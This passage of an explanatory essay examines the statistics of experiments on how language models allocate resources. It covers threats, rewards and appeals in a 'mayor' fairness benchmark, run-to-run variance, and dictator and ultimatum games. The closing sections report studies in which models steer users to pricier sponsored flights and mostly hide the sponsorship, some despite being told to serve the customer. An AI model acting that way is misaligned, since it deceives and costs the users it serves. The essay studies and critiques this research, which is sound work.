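The further t is from zero, the harder it is to put the result down to chance. With ten models, the test has nine degrees of freedom, and the reference table *Critical Values of Student's t Distribution* gives thresholds of 2.262 for significance at the 5% level and 3.250 at the 1% level. A result passes the 5% threshold if a cue with no average effect would produce a t that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Applying the same calculation to all the published changes gives these values:

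| Added text (the paper's label) | t for fairness | t for ROI | t for SWF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised reward ("Temptation") | 3.0 | −3.2 | 2.0 |
| Threat | 3.8 | −2.5 | 2.2 |
| Appeal ("Identification") | 3.1 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Appeal ("Internalization") | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

With the promise and the threat, both the rise in fairness and the fall in ROI are significant at the 5% level. The change in SWF score is not significant for any of the four texts. So there is decent evidence that the incentive texts made these models' allocations more equal and less efficient, but weaker evidence that they improved the balance between the two, even by the benchmark's own formula.

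Correcting DeepSeek-V3.1's misprinted fairness score under the promised reward strengthens the first result, raising t from 3.0 to above 5. The misprint showed a fall in fairness, which made the responses look more varied than they were.

The same method can test whether the promise and the threat increased fairness more than the two appeals did. For each model, the difference is the average change in fairness under the promise and the threat minus the average change under the appeals. It averages 0.055 across the ten models, with a t of about 3.4, which is significant at the 1% level. The difference is positive for every model except DeepSeek-V3.1, and correcting the misprint makes it positive there too. Shi and colleagues' claim that the promise and the threat produced larger shifts than the appeals is therefore well supported.

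The test treats the ten models as independent examples of language models in general, but two come from DeepSeek, two from Google and two from OpenAI, and the researchers picked all ten from the top and bottom of one leaderboard. Models from the same company may share training data and methods, so the ten probably provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

A significant average also does not show that any particular model responded. The 0.02 rise in o3's fairness under the threat could easily be chance. Establishing that it isn't would take repeated runs of the same prompt, which the paper's figure on variance does not provide, since it compares results across different cues. All four changes for a model also start from the same baseline, so one unusually unequal baseline would make every text look effective for that model. (The comparison between incentives and appeals avoids this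 problem, because the baseline cancels out.)

Finally, the experiment uses only one wording of each cue. Testing ten models on the same 15-word threat can provide good evidence about that threat, but much weaker evidence about threats in general, because a different threat might have had a different effect on all ten.

### Consequences or a command

The test cannot show why the promise and the threat had more effect than the appeals. Their wording, rather than the incentives, could be the reason, because both begin "You must be fair", while the appeals only describe fairness as a good thing. A model that obeyed that order and ignored the rest would produce much the same results as the published ones, with similar gains under the promise and the threat and smaller gains under the appeals.

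Equally strong responses to rewards and penalties would also fit the results. The researchers did not test the order on its own, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Kelman's study of schoolchildren and comic books has a similar limitation, because the group that conformed most had received both stronger instructions and a surer reward.

The order is also more specific than the appeals. A mayor might take "fair" to mean equal shares, or work in proportion to ability. In a division task with 2024 models, Cookson and colleagues replaced the request to divide things fairly with a purely mathematical version of their fairness test that mentioned neither fairness nor the allocation of goods. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then stopped sacrificing that standard when it conflicted with total benefit, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still seemed to put efficiency first. The researchers concluded that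 the word "fairness" had led the models to apply their own prior ideas of what is fair.

In the mayor experiment, the order links fairness to "the welfare of each member", which suggests giving everyone something. The feedback also includes the Gini coefficient, which the system prompt explains as a measure of inequality in commissions, so a mayor following the order has a specific number to lower. The appeal about justice refers to sharing opportunities "equitably", which is easier to reconcile with rewarding merit. Part of the gap between incentives and appeals could therefore come from how clearly each text presents equal shares as the goal.

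The comparison between the two appeals is also weak evidence about Kelman's theory. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman played people a recorded message promoting a new science education programme. One version, roughly like the appeal to team culture, associated support for the programme with groups the listeners thought well of. Another, roughly like the appeal to justice, explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Kelman found that the two versions produced different kinds of change. The attitudes of people who heard the version about values depended less on having the speaker in mind and carried over more readily to other issues. The mayor experiment measured only the size of the change under each appeal, which was almost the same for both.

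Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested incentives without a new command, but on a different task. Their paper, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, examined the popular claim that language models perform better when threatened or tipped. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under each of nine conditions, including a baseline with nothing added. Other prompts offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, threatened to punch the model or report it to HR, or included an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly every time.

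The threats and tips had no meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Of the 15 statistically significant differences from baseline, 14 involved Google's two Gemini Flash models, and some of those were drops in accuracy. The shutdown email, the closest match to the mayor's dismissal, lowered the Gemini models' scores because they sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar payment produced the largest improvement, nearly ten percentage points, but only for one model on the engineering questions.

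A question already calls for a correct answer, so offering a tip for one adds an incentive but no new goal. Meincke and colleagues found that such tips had almost no effect, which fits the idea that the order caused most of the effect in the mayor experiment. This support is fairly weak, however, because accuracy depends on ability, and a threat can't give a model chemistry knowledge it lacks. Any model is able to assign the next task to someone else, so an incentive could quite possibly change choices like that without changing test scores.

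All four texts also push the mayor towards fairness, which is already a goal in the baseline prompt. The July 2026 abstract by Shi and colleagues describes the models' allocations as "highly manipulated", which seems too strong for models that became fairer when their operator pressed for fairness. No text promised the mayor a stronger position for raising output or for sending more work to one favoured member, so the results don't show whether the mayor would yield to any incentive or would resist pressure to be unfair.

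## How to measure variation across repeated runs

In the mayor benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score was 0.22 higher under the threat of dismissal than at baseline, and o3's was 0.02 higher. Whether the threat caused either rise depends on how much the scores vary anyway. Two scores can differ for four reasons:

| Source of spread | What differs | Example in the mayor experiment |
|---|---|---|
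| Run | Nothing in the input | The same prompt and the same 50 tasks, a second time |
| Instance | The task | Another of the 63 task sequences |
| Wording | The phrasing of one cue | "You risk dismissal" or "you could lose your post" |
| Cue | The kind of pressure | A threat or an appeal to justice |

To show that a threat works, an experimenter has to compare its effect with the variation that runs, instances and wordings produce by themselves, and find that the effect is larger. The mayor experiment used only one text per cue, so this comparison cannot be made for wording.

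### What the benchmark's variance figure measures

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues plot the variance of each model's scores "across different social-influence settings". They single out Claude Sonnet 4 and Hunyuan-TurboS for their high variance, which they take as evidence that these models are strongly susceptible to outside influence.

Between-condition variance describes how far apart a model's averages are under the different added texts. Across the published averages for the baseline and the four texts, the standard deviation in fairness is about 0.095 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.065 for Hunyuan-TurboS and 0.023 for o3. These figures don't measure how much a model's allocations change when it gets the same prompt twice.

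Run-to-run variance still affects them, because the five averages would differ a little by chance even if no text had any effect. Roughly,

variance between averages = variance caused by the cues + chance variance of one average

A high figure can come from a model that responds to threats, rewards or persuasion, or from one whose decisions vary erratically between runs. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how much results vary by chance, but the published tables have no standard errors. The abstract of the July 2026 version does not mention repeated runs.

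The only hint of how much scores vary between runs comes from baselines that differ between the leaderboard and the appendix. The SWF scores differ by 2.24 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by only 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. If both pairs come from reruns, chance affects Claude Sonnet 4's score a lot and DeepSeek-V3-0324's hardly at all, but two pairs are far too few to be sure.

A real repeat would have been affordable, since the researchers' cost table implies that a second baseline for all ten models in the persuasion test would have cost about $950. They could then have analyzed the second baseline as if it contained a cue. Any "effect" would have been due to chance, so they could have compared the effects of the real cues against it.

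### The standard error of a cue's effect

Suppose an allocator works through each instance once without a cue and once with it. A simple model of the two scores is

score without the cue = m_i + e

score with the cue = m_i + d + a_i + b_w + e′

Here m_i is the model's usual score on instance i, and d is the cue's average effect, which the experimenter wants to know. The terms a_i and b_w are how much the effect differs from that average on instance i and with wording w, and e and e′ are run noise. Subtracting the first score from the second removes m_i, so it does not matter that some instances are harder to share out equally than others. This is why it helps to test the baseline and the cue on the same instances.

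Let σ_a, σ_b and σ_e be the standard deviations of the instance, wording and run terms. The standard error of the measured effect is then

SE = √( σ_b²/W + σ_a²/N + 2σ_e²/(N × R) )

where N is the number of instances, R is the number of runs of each instance in each condition, and W is the number of wordings, spread evenly over the runs. Run noise counts twice because both scores contain it. More runs shrink only the last term. With a single wording, σ_b² stays at full size however many runs and instances the experimenter adds.

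In an invented example, 63 instances have one run each, with a run SD of 0.10, an instance-by-cue SD of 0.08 and a wording-by-cue SD of 0.06. Without the wording term, the standard error is √((0.0064 + 0.02)/63) ≈ 0.020. An effect of 0.08, about the average effect of the promise and the threat, is then 3.9 standard errors from zero, which looks like strong evidence. Adding 0.06² for the wording to the squared standard error raises the standard error to 0.063, so the same effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

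| Design | Relative cost | Standard error | Size of a 0.08 effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run, wording ignored | 1 | 0.020 | 3.9 SE |
| One wording, one run, wording counted | 1 | 0.063 | 1.3 SE |
| One wording, 100 runs, wording counted | 100 | 0.061 | 1.3 SE |
| Nine wordings, one run, wording counted | 1 | 0.029 | 2.8 SE |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold makes almost no difference here. The design with nine wordings needs no more runs than the original, because each wording is used for only seven of the 63 instances, chosen at random. With this design, the effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

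The figures of 3.9 and 1.3 are both correct, but they suit different purposes. An operator who plans to put one particular sentence in the system prompt can leave out the wording term, because only that sentence's effect matters. A researcher who wants to say that models respond to threats in general has to include the term, since that claim also covers threats worded differently.

The formula also allows a rough check on the real results, even without a measured run SD. A fairness score in the benchmark lies between 0.083 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.46. Even with that much variation, Claude Sonnet 4's rise of 0.22 under the threat would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, counting run noise alone, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. For o3, the rise of 0.02 would reach two standard errors only if the run SD were below about 0.05, and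 the paper does not report the run SD.

### How much wording matters in practice

The wording SD of 0.06 in the example is made up, and real estimates of the effect of wording vary a lot between tasks. Most methods for estimating this effect come from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that splits the variance of scores into parts with different causes.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to simulated ratings of 120 short texts written by language learners. Three simulated models rate every text five times under each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated runs with one model and one version agree closely, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.93 out of 1. But the coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 when other models and other versions count as equally acceptable. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while one run with each of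 the four versions raises it to 0.84. Because the data are artificial, these numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any actual model.

Kishore also shows that a handful of wordings is too few to measure wording variance well. With four wordings, the 95% confidence interval for one variance component runs from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, with two experts checking that they mean the same thing. A paraphrase that changes the meaning is a different cue, as when a rewording of the mayor's threat drops the order to be fair.

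In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had language models judge whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. Similarly, rewording a cue might leave the average effect across ten models unchanged while altering the results for particular models.

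Messing warns that standard errors can be too small when they leave out a source of variation, whichever source dominates. In the two applications for which Messing reports the size of this error, safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and judge were 53% to 70% too small. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the calculated interval narrows around an estimate that still contains the ignored error. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything, finding where the variance lies, and spending the budget there.

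Repeated runs are still useful. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analyses 12,000 answers to a question about unusual uses for plastic bottles, and attributes between 11% and 34% of the variance to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares pairs of models on the same questions and finds that run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Run noise is also larger in the worked example, where it makes up about three-quarters of the variance before wording is included. An experimenter with few instances should probably add runs as well as wordings.

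### Spread in dictator games

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game's instructions and ran each version ten times at temperature 1, which gave up to 100 decisions per model and condition. They then varied the system prompt, the amount of money and the unit. The eight models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none was newer than spring 2025.

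Most models usually split the money equally. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most of them. A long system prompt associated with DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing.

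Einwiller and colleagues describe their results somewhat inconsistently. They list Llama among the models that the longer prompts made more generous, then cite it as a model whose splits did not change significantly. They also describe a marked shift in DeepSeek under its own prompt, but later say that it barely departed from an equal split in any setting.

Their plots combine all 100 decisions, so a wide spread could mean that a model answers the same version of the question differently each time, or that it answers each version consistently but gives different answers to different versions. The data are enough to distinguish these explanations. The spread among the ten runs of one version measures run noise, and the spread among the ten versions' averages, after subtracting the part due to run noise, measures the effect of wording.

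Treating the 100 decisions as independent understates the standard error if wording has an effect, because there are only ten wordings. With the SDs from the worked example (0.06 for wording and 0.10 for runs), the standard error of the average gift is 0.021, but the usual formula for 100 independent decisions would give 0.012.

### Reliability scores in EconEvals

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment more like the mayor experiment. A model assigns four workers to tasks of different sizes over 30 periods. Bigger tasks pay more, and the company earns more when productive workers get them. The prompt gives the model two conflicting goals, to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in total pay, without specifying their weights. Equal pay costs the company roughly 30% of its highest possible revenue. Each run gets a score from 0 (the most equal allocation)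 to 1 (the most efficient).

The February 2026 version covers 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Fifteen had average scores of 0.33 or lower, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69, leaned towards efficiency. This default is very different from the one in the mayor benchmark, perhaps because the prompt includes a direct instruction to keep pay differences small. The difference suggests that changing the task can matter more than the persuasive texts did.

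Fish and colleagues ran each model on the same 18 instances and defined reliability as one minus the standard deviation of the scores. Twelve models had a reliability of at least 0.80. Here are some examples from both ends:

| Model | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
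| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Claude 4.1 Opus's runs fell into two groups, which its average does not show. Every run scored either below 0.4, close to equality, or above 0.8, close to efficiency. Fifteen runs near 0 and three near 1 would produce an average and a reliability close to the published ones. If a cue then moved two more runs from near 0 to near 1, the average would rise by about 0.1, and a reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the model had become slightly more efficiency-minded in every run.

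When Fish and colleagues gave the models a single goal, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 out of 1 for achieving it. Its low reliability here evidently comes from prioritising different goals in different runs, not from an inability to optimise for either one.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, each instance contributes one score, so the measure mixes run noise with differences between instances. Running every instance twice would separate them, because half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the run variance. Second, models with averages near 0 or 1 tend to score as more reliable, because their scores have little room to vary. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.01 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.10, so Claude 4.5 Opus could hardly have had a reliability below 0.9. Claude 4.1 Opus's average allowed a standard deviation of up to about 0.40, and its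 actual value was 0.35.

Fish and colleagues tested changes to the prompt only in a separate experiment, in which six models chose between money now and more money later for a named user. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the results, and changing the name, which they did across 36 names, had no significant effect. Rewriting the instructions is a much larger change than replacing a name, so this result may not apply to it.

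### Disagreement between single decisions

Many real allocations end in a yes or a no, and averages are of little use to someone with a single claim. If a model approves a claim with probability p, two runs disagree when the first approves and the second rejects, or the other way round. The probability of this is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the model approves a claim with probability p = 0.9, two runs on that claim will give different answers 18% of the time. This is a problem for any agency that has promised to treat equal claims equally.

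*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, called outcome consistency, for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task. This equals one minus twice the disagreement rate.

| p | Disagreement between two runs | Outcome consistency |
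|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define to include consistency and several other properties. A model can be consistent and still perform badly. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, as would a model that rejected every claim.

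With few runs, the measure overstates consistency. A model that decides as if by coin toss has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score with five runs per task is 0.2, because five tosses can never split evenly. Counting the pairs of runs that disagree avoids this bias. If nine of ten runs approve a claim, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the estimated rate of disagreement is 20%.

Disagreement also has to be calculated for each claim separately and then averaged. Suppose a model always approves half of the claims and approves each of the others with probability 0.5. The average disagreement is 25%. Putting the overall approval rate of 75% into the formula would give 37.5%, because this would count real differences between claims as inconsistency.

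Detecting a cue's effect on a single claim can take many runs. If a threat lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.8, ten runs in each condition give a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference in approval rates, which is larger than the effect itself. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error falls to 0.05, so the effect is two standard errors.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

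Setting the temperature to 0 to remove run noise can hide a model's indecision. Messing notes that the software then picks the most probable token at every step, even when several are almost equally probable. If a model answers with a single word and gives "approve" a probability of 55%, it will approve every time. A cue that lowers the probability from 55% to 45% reverses every decision, while a much stronger cue that lowers it from 95% to 55% appears to have no effect. Repeated runs at a higher temperature, or the token probabilities themselves, would show both shifts.

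The Thinking Machines engineers found that outputs can still vary because of how servers batch requests. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling, not the arithmetic.

Caching, like batching, can cause variation between identical requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined the effect of caching by sending every request alone, so that grouping could not vary. A server can save work by storing its calculations for text it has already processed and reusing them when a new request begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the rounding. Allocation experiments seem particularly exposed because they send the same long system prompt repeatedly, so the first run may calculate everything from scratch while later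 runs use the cache.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much token probabilities vary across graphics processors and batch sizes. The variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It should therefore not affect clear-cut claims, but it may affect borderline ones.

Scores on whole tests can vary widely between runs. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Atil and colleagues for double-digit swings between repeated runs of the same tests.

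Forcing identical results can also slow other users' requests. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required identical results cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every other request had to use the slower calculations too. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

Making a model fully deterministic would remove only the run noise. Kishore points out that a low temperature does not reduce differences between prompts. In the worked example with one wording, the 0.08 effect would still be 1.3 standard errors even without run noise.

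## When the incentive rewards a worse decision

The promises and threats in the mayor experiment encouraged fairness. Incentives often encourage worse decisions, such as keeping money, serving a sponsor or breaking a rule to finish a job. The dictator game is the simplest test of this, because the model's character keeps every dollar it does not give away.

### Near-equal splits that depend on the role

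*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. In this version of the game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything. A refusal cannot hurt A, so a purely self-interested Player A offers nothing.

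Most of the models offered close to half the pot. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

The role made a large difference to some models. Cook and colleagues asked each model either to advise Player A or to play as Player A, and described the playing role in the first or third person. The table gives the offers their regressions imply when the prompt doesn't ask for an explanation.

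| Model | Advising A | Playing A (third person) | Playing A (first person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adviser that protects its client's money is arguably doing its job, so the low figures in the first column are not evidence of greed. But Mistral Small's offer depends so much on whose money it is that the model is unlikely to have a general preference for equal splits.

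The first-person prompt also makes the user the other player, so a generous offer may come from a trained habit of pleasing users. Cook and colleagues raise this possibility.

Some of the models also seem to have misread the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game A doesn't need B's acceptance. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but reasoned that the other player would accept a tiny amount. An offer of half could therefore reflect a mistaken concern about refusal rather than generosity.

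### The price of inequality in the Fehr–Schmidt formula

To put a number on the models' dislike of unequal splits, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For a pot of 1, the value of offering p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than B, and the third for ending up with less. For a player who doesn't care about equality, α and β are both zero.

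The estimate of α for Phi 4 is about 1.48. At that value, keeping all of a $100 pot is worth 100 − 148 = −48. Giving away $40 is worth 60 − 1.48 × 20, or about 30, and giving away half is worth 50. An even split is worth more than keeping everything whenever α is above 0.5.

The formula also allows for noise by converting values into probabilities as a language model does with token scores, with a noise parameter in place of the temperature. For Phi 4 that parameter is about 0.31, which makes an offer of half about 23 times as likely as an offer of nothing.

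For people, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts α at about 0.42 and β at about 0.49. At an α of 0.42, keeping the whole $100 is worth 58, so this average person would give nothing. There is a possible mix-up in the comparison, because Fehr and Schmidt used α for the penalty on having less and Cook and colleagues use it for the penalty on having more. If the meta-analysis follows the original labels, the figure to compare is 0.49, and keeping everything is worth 51 against 50 for an even split. The conclusion survives either way. Apart from Maverick, at about 0.17, every model with an estimate has an α between 1.5 and 3.7. (Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.)

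But a single α cannot describe every model. Below an even split, the formula gives a straight line, so the best offer is either nothing or half. A model that offers nothing as an adviser and half as a player would need a different α for each role.

### The same payoffs as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a trader holds $100,000 of foreign currency and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the trader does best by offering no discount.

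Offers dropped sharply towards zero. Both Llama 4 models gave nothing in the currency versions, although Scout had offered almost half as a player. In general, offers fell as the disguises made the other party more anonymous and the situation less like sharing a pot.

This is good evidence that the equal splits depend on the model recognising a situation as one of sharing, but weaker evidence that the models' fairness is fragile. Few people would think a trader unfair for refusing to sell below the market price, so a person with stable values might also give half in the first game and nothing in the second. The models' reasoning also suggests that the disguise worked partly because it made them less likely to draw on the academic literature on such games, so some of the original generosity may have been recall of what people do in experiments.

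Cook and colleagues found these disguises through substantial trial and error. Their results show that such wordings exist, but an arbitrary rewording might have a much smaller effect.

### Personas and control vectors

Playing a character had little effect on most models' offers. Cook and colleagues had each model play 60 fictional Americans from an Nvidia dataset, each with an age, job, education and short biography, and collected about 25,000 decisions per model. Differences between the personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, according to the regression table (the text gives 69%), and between 1% and 6% for the other six models. Typically, a model kept its near-equal split but changed its justification. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and attributed this to professional values.

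Gemma 3 was also the only model that showed no generosity without a persona, and adding one generally raised its offers. Its offers were lower when the persona had a degree in business, education or a technical subject than with other personas.

Control vectors worked more reliably. A control vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations while it runs. To find one, Cook and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable", and recorded the difference in its internal state. Adding that difference moved offers in the dictator game towards nothing or towards half, depending on the direction. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 offered half.

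A control vector doesn't change the prompt, so it is not a cue. An operator running an open-weight model could use one, but a grant applicant could not. Auditing the operator's prompts would not reveal its use.

### Larger stakes

In experiments, higher stakes sometimes make people less generous. Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in north-east India with pots of up to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours of local wages, and found that the offered share fell as the pot grew. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) repeated the design with ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They added a pot of 200,000 rupees and asked each model 150 times per condition.

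Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its share steadily as the stakes rose, and it offered just 2% on average. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly flat at 4%. The other eight went up and down with no consistent direction. People in the Indian study had offered 19% on average, compared with 45% for GPT-5.1, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20% for Claude Opus 4.1. (The paper's text puts Kimi K1.5 above the human average, but its table gives 6%.)

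Proposers in ultimatum games normally offer around 40%. The human figure here is unusually low because the instructions in the Indian study explain at length why a proposer should offer the minimum. Polachek and colleagues kept that passage in their prompt, so their experiment also measures how far a model follows advice to be selfish. GPT-5.1 largely did not follow it. In the dictator version, the prompt gives the same advice more briefly, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it almost every time.

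Five of the ten models gave away more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. A strategic player would do the opposite, because the recipient can punish a low offer only in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure of strategic reasoning, but the ultimatum prompt also contained a longer argument for selfishness, which may have contributed.

Two smaller changes to the prompt had effects that would be odd in a person. Telling models that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine of them, although prior wealth had no significant effect on people. A version meant to encourage human-like behaviour raised the offers of seven models, even though it only repeated the standard prompt's opening request to respond as if human.

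Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with pots from $10 to $10,000 and no advice about what to offer (*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, University of Chicago working paper).

| Model | Average offer | Change when the pot grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 |
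| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 |

Four of the six models shifted in the same direction as humans, but stake size explained less than 10% of the variation in every model except Llama 3.2, where it explained 37%. The role mattered more here too. In the $10 game against another AI, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person.

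GPT-5 mini came closest to textbook self-interest but was not the best at making money. It often recommended an offer of around 1%, on the theory that a rational opponent accepts anything. If a person refuses less than 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assumed, a human client who followed this advice against another human would lose about 92% of the available payoff. Models that offered more than half also wasted money, but their offers would be accepted.

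### Sponsored flights

A commercial sponsor creates a different conflict, because the model's operator gains at the user's expense. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, the newest from November 2025. The system prompt suggests but does not require that the assistant favour sponsoring airlines. When a user asks for a flight, the model can recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. The model is recommending a flight rather than allocating resources, but its choice determines whether the user keeps several hundred dollars.

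Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The average rate was 64% for users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% for those who seemed disadvantaged. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time.

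Following the operator's suggestion partly reflects steerability, so it is important to know whether the models responded to the suggestion or to the money. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000, then estimated how much each affected the choice. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less when the extra cost was large relative to the user's wealth. The commission had a much less consistent effect, which was close to zero for many models. Some of them may have already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could add little, but the pattern suggests that the request mattered more than the size of the reward. The tips and threats that Meincke and colleagues tested also had little overall effect.

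*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that recommend books. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books almost identically. When told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often and added caveats to the alternatives.

Wu and colleagues tried two other wordings of the sponsorship instruction, and neither produced average rates significantly different from the original's (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66). These are averages across models, so changes in individual models could have cancelled out.

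When the prompt explicitly ordered models to serve the customer or the company, most shifted at least partly toward that party's interests. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often whichever party the prompt named. An operator therefore cannot safely assume that an instruction to put users first will work.

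In a second test, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of cases across conditions. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, but on average 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

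### A replication and a user's defence

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open models, including two Qwen models from February and April 2026. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The problem extends beyond the original 23 models.

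The numbers may match less closely than Maier and colleagues calculated. They measured 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with 70%, which they derived by treating a published coefficient of 0.85 as log-odds. But the coefficients in that column look like probabilities already, because they all lie between 0 and 1, and the 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus would mean a 50% rate if it were log-odds. If they are probabilities, the original figure is 85% and the gap is 24 points instead of nine.

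Two mistakes in the first attempt at the replication made the models appear to behave well. A language model judged each reply but was allowed only 64 tokens, which it used up on hidden reasoning before it could give a verdict. The software recorded every trial as unclear, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%. The second mistake let the judge read the assistant's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared. The judge counted this as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

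Users can easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When the user's message included this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

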